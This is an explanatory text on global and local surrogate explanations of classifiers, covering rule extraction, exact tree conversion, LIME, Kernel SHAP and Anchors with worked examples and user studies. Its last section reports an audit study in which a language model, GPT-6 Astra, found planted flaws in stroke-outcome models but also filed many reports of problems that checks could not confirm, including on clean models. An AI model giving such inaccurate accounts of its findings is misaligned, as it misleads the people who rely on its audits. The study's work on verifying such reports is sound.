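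These questions tested whether the students understood the surrogate, not whether they understood the classifier. Bastani and colleagues therefore also checked the surrogates' answers against the models they copied. On the four diabetes questions where this was possible, all of the tree's answers were correct, as were three of the rule list's. Four questions are too few to rank the two forms, and people without machine learning training might find different things difficult.

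The trees also had higher fidelity than the rule lists and decision sets, but the comparison was not entirely fair. The rule algorithms needed numerical features split into ranges, which turned the controller's 4 inputs into 28. The decision-set algorithm could not handle the diabetes data, probably because that dataset has hundreds of features.

Better search can improve the rules. Vidal and Ferry point out that algorithms for learning optimal trees and rules from data also produce surrogates when trained on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. One such algorithm, CORELS, finds the best ordering of a fixed collection of candidate rules and proves that no other ordering is better. The proof covers only those candidate rules and the examples supplied. CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but few features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially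 with the number of features.

When the classifier is a tree ensemble (a model that combines many trees, such as a random forest), its branches can supply the candidate rules. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) select a small list of these rules by integer programming, a method for optimising yes/no choices. This requires access to the ensemble's trees as well as its outputs. They observe that earlier work on extracting rules from ensembles compared methods by predictive accuracy and neglected fidelity. They also distinguish ordinary fidelity, which they call external, from internal fidelity, which is whether the rule list and the ensemble reach their predictions in similar ways. One can estimate internal fidelity by comparing how the two models rank the features by importance.

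### Converting an ensemble exactly

Someone with access to an ensemble's trees can build a single tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble on every input. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm, published by Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer in 2020, that finds the smallest such tree. The tree's fidelity is 1 on any set of inputs, so it does not need to be estimated from a sample.

The conversion is possible because an ensemble's trees contain a finite number of thresholds. Together these thresholds cut the space of inputs into cells, and the ensemble's answer is constant within each cell. The smallest tree for a box B made up of such cells has S(B) splits, where

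S(B) = 0 if the ensemble gives one class throughout B, and otherwise
S(B) = the minimum of 1 + S(B₁) + S(B₂) over all ways of splitting B into B₁ and B₂ at a threshold

The algorithm uses dynamic programming, solving each box once and reusing the result. This is difficult because there can be so many boxes. With 10 features and 9 thresholds on each, there are 10 billion cells and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ boxes. Bounding rules let the algorithm skip most of them, and Vidal and Schiffer found optimal trees for many practical datasets. But finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard.

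The smallest exact copy can also be far too large to read. For example, a forest might have 21 trees, each of which tests a different yes/no feature and casts one vote. A single tree that copies the majority vote cannot end a path until one class has 11 votes, so it needs 705,432 leaves. TREPAN could express the same classifier in one split, "at least 11 of these 21 features".

An exact copy also reproduces the ensemble's behaviour on inputs that never occur, which may account for many of its leaves. Vidal and Ferry suggest restricting the conversion to boxes that contain data. The resulting tree is easier to find, but it is guaranteed to match the ensemble only within those boxes.

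### Combining local explanations

Another way to describe a whole classifier is to explain many individual predictions and then merge the explanations. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, turn attributions into a set of rules. For each class, their algorithm takes a sample of the inputs that the classifier assigns to it and proceeds as follows:

1. It computes attributions for each input and marks a feature as important if it has more than 1% of the total.
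2. It looks for sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of the inputs. It keeps a set only if adding any other feature would reduce the number of inputs it fits. In a small example with six inputs, this reduces 19 sets to 7 without losing information.
3. For each remaining set, it takes the inputs that the set fits and finds the smallest range of each feature that contains them all. These ranges form a box. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, a small decision tree divides it further.
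4. It repeatedly selects the box that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

Each selected box becomes a rule. For a network that predicts whether people will give blood, one rule was that a person will donate if their "recency" is between 1 and 4 and their "amount" is between 1,250 and 8,500. The ranges never extend beyond the observed data, so the rules don't cover inputs unlike any in the sample. But some ordinary inputs also fall outside every box and get no answer. On a dataset of wines, the rules had a precision of 0.85, but their F1 score, which also accounts for uncovered inputs, was only 0.66.

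Müller and colleagues ran the algorithm with three attribution methods and kept whichever rules matched the classifier best on the sample. The choice of method can change the rules considerably, even when the rules' fidelity is almost the same. The algorithm failed on only 13 of the 700 neural networks tested (50 for each of 14 datasets), either leaving a class without any rule or doing no better than chance.

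*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) keeps a small subset of the local surrogates. Similar inputs tend to have similar explanations, so many local surrogates are redundant. The procedure generates several hundred, measures each one's error on every input in the sample, and picks a few that work well as a group. It adds one surrogate at a time, choosing the one that most increases coverage (the share of inputs with a small error), most reduces the average error, or does best on a mixture of the two. For five surrogates, this greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 67% of the best possible coverage, and in experiments it came close to the optimum.

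Their main result is that about five surrogates could match the fidelity of 500 on many of the 12 datasets, and occasionally exceed it. In one case, they reduced 500 explanations of a random forest to four linear formulas. The forest distinguishes particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons, and the formulas agreed with physical theory. For instance, wider jets counted as evidence for gluons.

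However, a reader also needs to know which formula applies to a new input. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the one assigned to the most similar training example, so a full description of the surrogate must include the training data and a measure of similarity. Choosing formulas this way can also reduce fidelity. On a census dataset, a single linear formula for everyone had a lower average error on new inputs than the full set of local surrogates, although its error was acceptably small for only about 60% of people.

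### Size and fidelity

A surrogate's fidelity usually rises with its size, so a score at one size is a poor basis for comparing methods. Bonasera and Carrizosa cite the argument that an evaluation should cover several points along the trade-off between fidelity and size. Müller and colleagues do this in part when they compare their rules with those of Anchors, a method that finds a rule for one prediction at a time. They combined Anchors' rules into two sets, one with about as many rules as their own method produced and one with as many as were needed to cover as much of the sample as possible. The table gives average F1 scores, with the number of rules in brackets.

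| Dataset | CFIRE | Anchors, limited | Anchors, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 0.86 (14.0) | 0.56 (14.0) | 0.89 (68.5) |
| Wine | 0.66 (4.3) | 0.50 (4.3) | 0.87 (10.4) |
| Spam | 0.87 (9.2) | 0.45 (8.7) | 0.76 (21.7) |
| Dry beans | 0.91 (34.5) | 0.80 (34.5) | 0.87 (64.0) |

Extra rules can raise a single method's score a lot. On the credit data, they raised Anchors' score from 0.56 to 0.89. But CFIRE came within 0.03 of that with a fifth of the rules, and on spam and beans it did better than unlimited Anchors with about half as many rules or fewer. Wine is the clearest exception, since six more rules improved the score by 0.21. Unlimited Anchors scored higher than CFIRE on 8 of the 14 datasets.

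As Seppäläinen and colleagues selected more surrogates, the error fell quickly at first and levelled off after about five. In such cases, there is little reason to accept a larger explanation. In others, like the toy lender's diagonal boundary, halving a tree's error always takes twice as many leaves, and changing the form of the surrogate works better than enlarging it.

The size of a surrogate is hard to measure. TREPAN's tree for protein-coding DNA had 10 splits on average, compared with 155 for C4.5, but those 10 splits contained 36 conditions. CFIRE's rule count does not reflect how many conditions each rule has. The smaller of two surrogates is also not always easier to read, since the students understood a 31-node tree better than a shorter rule list.

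## Linear models and rules that explain one text prediction

A readable global surrogate of a text classifier is hard to build because the classifier may respond to thousands of words. Explaining a single prediction is easier, since the surrogate only has to cover the words of one text. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Anchors looks for a few words that are enough to keep the label the same.

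### How LIME works on text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only query access. For a text with d distinct words, it works as follows:

1. It picks a number s between 1 and d at random and deletes s randomly chosen words, including every repetition of them. By default, it makes 5,000 altered copies this way.
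2. It describes each copy by d numbers, z₁ to z_d, where zⱼ is 1 if word j is still present and 0 if not.
3. It submits each copy to the classifier and records the probability of the class that it is explaining.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It chooses K words and fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from the presence of those words.

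LIME measures closeness by the cosine distance between a copy's list of 1s and 0s and the original's list of 1s. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the weight π then depends only on t, the share of distinct words that are missing:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

Here ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. At that width, a copy missing a tenth of the words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has 0.02.

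The formula has a constant b and a weight wⱼ for each word, and LIME chooses them to minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ × (f(xᵢ) − b − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ)²

where xᵢ is the i-th copy and no more than K of the word weights may differ from zero. This is a special case of a more general objective, L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the surrogate's error near the text and Ω is a penalty for its complexity. For text, Ω is zero for up to K words and infinite for more.

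Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME selects the words with Lasso, a type of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until K words have nonzero weights, then refits those weights by weighted least squares.

The best-known example is a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. But when Ribeiro and colleagues explained one of its predictions, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the misleading words and retrained the classifier, its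 accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing between the two versions by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that did worse on the web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the words a classifier uses. They applied it to interpretable classifiers of book and DVD reviews, which used at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A simpler method, which repeatedly deletes the word with the largest effect, did much worse on decision trees because deleting a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

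LIME cannot show, for example, that a classifier relies on word order, because it deletes words but never rearranges the ones that remain.

### A two-word example

Suppose LIME is explaining the probability that the text "not good" is positive. Only four versions of the text are possible. The table gives the classifier's score for each one, followed by the scores from two linear surrogates, one that weights all four versions equally and one that uses LIME's default weights.

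| Words present | Classifier | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, default weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.20 |
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.90 |
| "not" | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, a word's coefficient is the average score of the versions that contain it minus the average score of those that do not:

good: (0.20 + 0.90)/2 − (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = +0.15
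not: (0.20 + 0.30)/2 − (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = −0.45

The surrogate is therefore 0.625 + 0.15 × good − 0.45 × not. Each of its four errors is 0.125 in size, so the squared errors sum to 0.0625. The squared deviations of the classifier's scores from their mean sum to 0.2875, so R² is 1 − 0.0625/0.2875, or about 0.78.

The +0.15 coefficient for "good" is an average of two opposite effects. Adding "good" lowers the score by 0.10 when "not" is present and raises it by 0.40 when "not" is absent. A linear formula has only one coefficient for each word, so it cannot represent both effects. The +0.15 could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that "good" raised the score of "not good", when deleting "good" raises that score from 0.20 to 0.30.

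LIME's default weights reverse the sign of the coefficient of "good". The full text has a weight of 1, each single word has 0.50, and the empty text has only 0.0003. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit the three versions with non-negligible weight almost exactly, with coefficients of −0.10 for "good" and −0.70 for "not". Its weighted R² is above 0.999, although it gives the empty text a score of 1.00 when the classifier gives 0.50. If the four versions occur equally often, the coefficient of "good" changes sign at a kernel width of about 0.5, twice the default.

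The −0.10 is the effect of "good" in this text, and the +0.15 is its average effect over all four versions. But an explanation that lists only words and coefficients does not show which of the two it contains.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, as the number of altered copies of the text grows, LIME's coefficients converge to values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. They derive a formula for these values, leaving out the step that selects K words, and apply it to classifiers simple enough that the right answer is known.

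If a classifier outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and every other word gets 0. If it outputs 1 only when p particular words are all present, the formula gives each of them roughly

6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

in a long text with a wide kernel. That is 0.5 each for two words and 0.3 each for three, while the remaining words get almost nothing.

The coefficients are also additive, meaning that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The explanation of a random forest is thus the average of the explanations of its trees. Additivity also makes it possible to work out more complicated cases by hand. One of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples is a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With a, e and o standing for the presence of "about", "everything"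 and "food", the output is

o + ae − oae

When all three words are present, "food" gets about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" get about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each.

For a linear classifier, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the classifier's weight for that word and the word's TF-IDF value in the text. TF-IDF turns a text into a vector by multiplying how often each word occurs in the text by a measure of how rare it is elsewhere, then rescaling the vector to a fixed length. The factor exceeds 1 because this rescaling increases the values of the remaining words when LIME deletes others.

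These results are reassuring, but the theorem requires far more copies than LIME's 5,000. The required number contains the factor d⁹ × exp(10/ν²), and at the default width the exponential alone is more than 10⁶⁹. Even so, 5,000 copies produced coefficients close to the predicted ones in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments.

### Why two runs can disagree

LIME deletes words at random from copies of the text, so each run fits its formula to a different sample. If the fifth and sixth most influential words have nearly equal coefficients, a five-word explanation can include one of them in one run and the other in the next. Making more copies reduces this random error but takes more queries to the classifier.

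Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts to measure how much its explanations varied. With a classifier that separated cryptography posts from electronics posts, every run on one post selected the same three words, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". With a classifier that separated Christianity posts from atheism posts, different runs on the same post could select different words, and many of the words chosen often were uninformative. Both classifiers were more than 90% accurate, so a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how stable its explanations will be. An uninformative word is not necessarily an error by LIME, as the "Posting" example showed.

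The coefficients would still depend on kernel width even with more copies. Mardaoui and Garreau found a review in which the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default width unsatisfactory.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in artificial numerical data, where they knew which features mattered in each region. With its default settings, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the regions. When they sampled ten times closer to one of the inputs, it selected the features that mattered within that input's region. LIME users can at least repeat the analysis with several random samples and widths, and distrust any word whose weight changes sign.

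### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP uses the same linear regression as LIME but replaces the closeness weights. For a copy that keeps k of the d words, the weight is

π = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, so the formula has to match the classifier exactly on both, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains. As a result, the constant is the score of the empty text, and the coefficients add up to the difference between the two scores.

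Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that this regression yields Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. In a text, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words to an empty text.

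The two words in "not good" can be added in two orders. Adding "good" first changes the score from 0.50 to 0.90, and adding it second changes the score from 0.30 to 0.20. Its coefficient is the average of +0.40 and −0.10, which is +0.15. For "not", the changes are −0.20 and −0.70, so its coefficient is −0.45. These coefficients are the same as with equal weights, which always happens with two words but not generally with more. The constant is now 0.50 instead of 0.625, and 0.50 + 0.15 − 0.45 gives the full text's score of 0.20. "Good" still has a positive coefficient, although deleting it from the full text would raise the score.

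LIME gives the most weight to nearly complete copies, while Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty. In a text of 20 words, Kernel SHAP gives a copy that keeps or lacks exactly one word a weight of 0.05, about 49,000 times that of a copy with ten words. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes several attribution methods as solutions to one least-squares problem with different weights. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the Shapley weights and LIME's weights divided the credit for non-linear effects quite differently.

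A 20-word text has more than a million possible subsets of words, so Kernel SHAP normally samples them, which makes its results vary between runs. Users must also choose what replaces the missing words, since that determines the scores that the regression fits.

Even exact Shapley values can credit words that have no effect on the prediction for a given text. In the "food" example, the values are 2/3 for "food" and 1/6 each for "about" and "everything". Yet if the review contains "food", deleting either or both of the other words does not change the prediction. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) regard this kind of result as a basic flaw in both LIME and local Shapley values. They show that when a model uses different features in different regions of the input space, features from one region can receive credit for a prediction in another. This happens because both methods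 change the features that determine the region.

Crediting a word whose deletion would not change the prediction may not always be a mistake. If a classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains "superb" or "masterpiece", and the review contains both, then deleting either one alone changes nothing. A method that tests only single deletions would give both words zero and leave the prediction unexplained, while Shapley values give them 0.5 each. The coefficients are therefore suited to finding which words support a prediction, including those that would matter only if others were removed, but not to finding what a particular edit would do.

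### Anchors

Linear explanations do not show which other texts they apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a review containing "not bad", where LIME's explanation might lead a reader to think that "not" is generally a positive word. Their alternative is a rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the classifier will answer positive". They call such a rule an anchor if it has a high enough precision:

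precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z contains the words in A)

Here x is the original text and z is a randomly altered copy. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. Among the rules that qualify, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of altered copies the rule applies to.

The classifier labels "not good" negative because its score is below 0.5. Both versions that contain "not" are negative, so the rule "not" has a precision of 1. Of the two versions that contain "good", one is negative and one is positive, so the rule "good" has a precision of 0.5. The anchor is therefore "not" alone, with a coverage of 0.5. Unlike the linear surrogates, the anchor doesn't assign a misleading sign to "good".

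But the rule might still fail on "not bad", which deleting words from the text would never produce. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure that instead replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech. It could turn "good" into "bad" and show that "not" alone is not enough. An anchor's precision, like fidelity, therefore depends on the inputs used to measure it.

The number of possible rules doubles with every extra word, so the algorithm builds rules one word at a time. It starts with an empty rule and tries adding each word of the text. To save queries, it treats choosing among the candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. It keeps querying the classifier about the apparent best candidate and its closest rival until it can separate them with enough confidence. At each stage, it keeps the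 ten best rules and extends them by another word. It then returns the qualifying rule with the highest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

Anchors can become very long when a prediction is close to the classifier's boundary. For a person with a predicted 0.57 probability of a high income, the anchor had nine conditions, so it would apply to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be more useful in such cases.

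Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed how Anchors behaves on text when its search is exhaustive. They also noticed that the published software differs from the original description. By default, it replaces each word outside the rule with the placeholder "UNK" with probability ½, and it looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage.

Because of these choices, an anchor can omit a word that the classifier needs if the word is repeated often enough. Consider a classifier that labels a review "positive" only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times, the probability that the placeholder replaces all four is 1/16, so the rule "good" has a precision of 93.75%. This is below the required 95%, so the anchor has to include both words. If "very" occurs five times, the probability drops to 1/32 and the precision of "good"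 alone rises to 96.9%, so the anchor omits "very" even though the classifier still needs it. LIME avoids this problem by deleting all occurrences of a word together.

For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Anchors adds words in order of their weight in the classifier multiplied by their rarity. They tested this on three sets of reviews by measuring the overlap between actual and predicted anchors (the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either). The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. For predictions with a probability below 0.75, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When the classifier is very confident, many short rules reach 95% precision, and the software picks one more or less at random. An anchor may therefore be just one of several sets of words that are enough to fix the label.

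### Fluent rewrites and more flexible surrogates

*LIME-LLM* keeps LIME's linear surrogate but replaces words instead of deleting them. For each text, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 altered copies by filling gaps in the text and leaving the other words unchanged. The replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label in half the copies and change it in the other half. When the surrogate is fitted, each copy's weight combines its word overlap with the original text and its similarity in meaning.

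The experiments covered 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets. Human annotators had marked the important words in each text. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen marked word above a randomly chosen unmarked one. A random ranking would score 0.5. Integrated Gradients needs access to the classifier's internals, and LLiMe has a language model paraphrase the text freely.

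| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on every dataset, but the scores measure plausibility, not fidelity. The method is also designed to mask words that seem important, such as strong sentiment words, so some of the agreement may come from what the language model learned about English and not from the classifier.

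LIME's scores are also suspiciously low. Noisy explanations should score about 0.5, but LIME scored 0.255 on grammar, so reversing its rankings would give 0.745 and beat every method in the table. The experiment may have read LIME's coefficients for one fixed class instead of the predicted class. The sentiment texts were half positive and half negative, so the rankings would be right for half of them and reversed for the other half, and the average score would be near 0.5. All the grammar texts were unacceptable sentences, so every ranking could be reversed. This is a guess, but until someone rules it out, the reported improvements over LIME of 34% to 135% are weak evidence that fluent text is better than deletion.

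Replacing words also changes what a coefficient means. If the language model turns "not good" into "not terrible", the change in score reflects both removing "good" and adding "terrible".

Another way to improve LIME is to change the surrogate. A decision tree that tests for "not" and then for "good" has four leaves, so it could exactly match all four scores in the earlier example. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fit an ordinary tree to the altered inputs and then replace each yes/no split with a gradual transition. This lets them adjust all the splits together by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

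When used to explain a neural network, the neural tree had a higher R² than LIME's linear surrogate on seven of eight datasets. All eight were numerical tables, not text. On California house prices, the neural tree scored 0.960, compared with 0.890 for an ordinary tree and 0.297 for the linear surrogate. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate did best, scoring 0.865 compared with 0.713 for the neural tree. A fair comparison requires testing each surrogate on inputs outside its training sample, because flexible models can overfit that sample.

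The neural tree's explanations varied more between runs than the linear surrogate's. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos scored how similar the explanations from repeated runs were, with 1 meaning identical directions. The linear surrogate scored at least 0.98 on every dataset, while the neural tree scored as low as 0.816, on images of handwritten digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation could help users find a more faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method once will not know whether they have the more faithful one.

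### Whether explanations help people predict a classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's outputs. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, they studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They made their predictions again after studying the same 16 examples with explanations. In the other test, they saw an input with its prediction and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

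Half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so participants could not do well by simply giving the correct answer. They also had to answer every question. The table shows how much explanations changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
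| Change with Anchors | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |

LIME clearly helped with the income records, but neither method had a clear effect on the film reviews. The intervals are wide enough to allow a benefit of up to about 10 points on text. One plausible reason is that income records always have the same few features, so what a participant learns from one record applies to the next, while two reviews may share hardly any important words. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them with edited inputs.

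Anchors had looked much better in its original study, in which 26 students predicted models' outputs on tables and on questions about images. On the same income dataset, students were right in 100% of the cases they answered after seeing one anchor, compared with 68.3% after seeing one LIME explanation. But they could answer "I don't know", and they answered only 43.1% of cases with an anchor, compared with 89.2% with LIME. If they had guessed the remaining cases and got half of them right, they would have been right in about 72% of all cases with an anchor and 66% with LIME. Anchors seem to help people recognise when they can make a prediction, and a test that requires an answer to every case would mostly not measure this benefit.

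Studies like these are expensive and usually small. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses an automatic predictor in place of people. The predictor receives a model's answers to yes/no questions, with explanations, and predicts the model's answers to new questions. The new questions come from a different distribution so that the predictor can't do well just by interpolating between the answers it was given.

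Explanations may be more useful for finding faults than for predicting outputs. In their 2016 study, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations of the newsgroup classifier and asked which words it should not use. They retrained the classifier without those words, showed the new explanations to other workers, and repeated this once more. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a worker's time in total, and the resulting classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages about religion. The workers had no training in machine learning. They did not have to predict outputs, only to notice that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

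## Language models that query a classifier and write its surrogate

In the methods described so far, a person chooses the form of the surrogate and an algorithm fits it. TREPAN always returns a tree, and LIME a weighted list of words. A language model that can run code can also choose which inputs to submit, which terms to include, and which of the classifier's behaviors to report as faults. In the study introduced earlier, Liu and Yang tested how well this works by planting faults in medical models and asking GPT-6 Astra to audit them.

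### An audit with planted flaws

The models used data from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical variables for each of 19,435 patients in the 1990s. Half predicted death within six months, and the other half predicted death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, a gradient boosting machine, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine (a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features). They then made three copies of each of the eight clean models and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave them 32 models to audit.

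The flaws were of three kinds:

- **Under-prediction.** The copy subtracts 1 from the log-odds of a subgroup, such as women who have lost half of their visual field.
- **Reversal.** The copy turns the effect of a known risk factor into its opposite. If f(x) is the log-odds for a drowsy patient and f(x′) is the log-odds for the same patient when alert, the copy returns f(x) − 2(f(x) − f(x′)). With values of −0.2 and −1, drowsiness adds 0.8 in the clean model. The copy returns −1.8, so drowsiness subtracts 0.8.
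- **Implausible step.** The copy adds or subtracts 1 above an arbitrary cut point, such as an age of 69.

These are large errors. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a risk of 50% to 73%.

GPT-6 Astra wrote Python code and ran it with its only tool. The code could call predict(X), which returned the audited model's log-odds for an array of inputs at once. Each model went through three separate sessions, and a typical session took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls.

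The prompt described the variables and the outcome and named the three kinds of problem to look for, but it did not mention planted flaws. The tool itself added the flaw to the model's output, so an error message could have revealed it. Before the first session, Liu and Yang noticed that the error messages from failed calls would have shown the layer of code that added the flaw, and they removed that layer from the messages. Afterwards, a program searched all 1,219 calls from these sessions and found no attempt to look inside the tool or the model.

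GPT-6 Astra had to end each reply with a block of data that a program could check against rules fixed in advance. For example, a report counted as finding a planted subgroup only if it stated at least half of the planted error and described a group that overlapped with the subgroup by at least half (the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either).

### The surrogates

Each surrogate calculates log-odds as a constant plus three types of term:

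- linear terms, such as 0.04 × age
- hinge terms, such as 0.06 × max(age − 70, 0)
- products of two inputs

A hinge term is zero up to its threshold and then rises or falls in a straight line. With the two example terms, the log-odds rise by 0.04 a year up to age 70 and by 0.10 a year after that. Two hinges can also approximate a step. For example, max(age − 69, 0) − max(age − 70, 0) is 0 up to age 69 and 1 from age 70. Tree-based models consist of many such steps, so an accurate copy of such a model can become very long.

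GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 on the patients who joined the trial later. Liu and Yang compared them with surrogates of the kind an analyst might fit, which used curves for the continuous variables, linear terms for the others and two interactions, and had a mean R² of 0.959. GPT-6 Astra's surrogate was more faithful for 28 of the 32 models. Both kinds did worst on the neural networks, where the mean R² was 0.941 for GPT-6 Astra's surrogates and 0.925 for the others.

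The difference of 0.017 is about 40% of the variance that the analyst's surrogate left unexplained. The result shows that a language model can write a highly faithful surrogate using queries alone. It does not show that the language model is better at choosing terms, because GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42. Fidelity usually rises with size, and nobody compared the two at the same size. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not take in 128 terms at a glance.

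### Real flaws, small steps and false reports

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. The three sessions on each model always had the same outcome, so the result amounts to 23 successes on 24 models (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). It missed only the smallest reversal, of a risk factor that added 0.29 to the log-odds in the clean model. In 68 of the 69 successful sessions, the planted flaw came first in the list of problems.

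The sessions produced 1,132 reports of problems, 1,089 of which a program could check by querying the model. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a reported reversal had to hold on average across patients. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the checked reports to fail, but 60% did. After seeing the results, they sorted the failures into three groups.

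| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Real but under 0.25 | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were small steps that the model did contain. All 409 came from the gradient boosting machines and explainable boosting machines, whose outputs are made of steps. Their median size was 0.15, which would move a risk of 50% to about 54%, and one in eight was below 0.05. GPT-6 Astra measured these steps correctly, but few would matter to a doctor.

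The program found no sign of the problems described in 164 reports, or 15% of those it could check. These reports may describe a single imaginary patient that GPT-6 Astra constructed, or nothing at all. The rate varied a lot by kind of problem, with 9% for steps and 55% for claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction. Only 22 of the claims about direction passed, and at least 21 of them must have been planted reversals, since 21 sessions found one. At most one of the other 92 or so claims about direction therefore passed.

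GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models, and the first problem on the list passed the check in only 6 of them. Being listed first is therefore good evidence that a problem is real only if the model has a serious flaw, and a user may not know whether it does. Liu and Yang recommend having the language model propose problems and a program check each one before a person reads it. The checks need only queries, so they use few resources and no patient data.

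### A script that did as well

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the same flaws through queries. It searched combinations of up to three conditions for badly predicted subgroups, checked the direction of each established risk factor, and looked for the largest step in each continuous variable. It found all 24 planted flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check.

The comparison favours the script. Its authors knew which three kinds of flaw they had planted, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it measure problems the same way the check did. They also improved it before the audit began, after an early version found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes. GPT-6 Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge and search procedure. But its prompt also listed the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment does not test the case where a language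 model should be most useful, when nobody knows what kind of flaw to expect.

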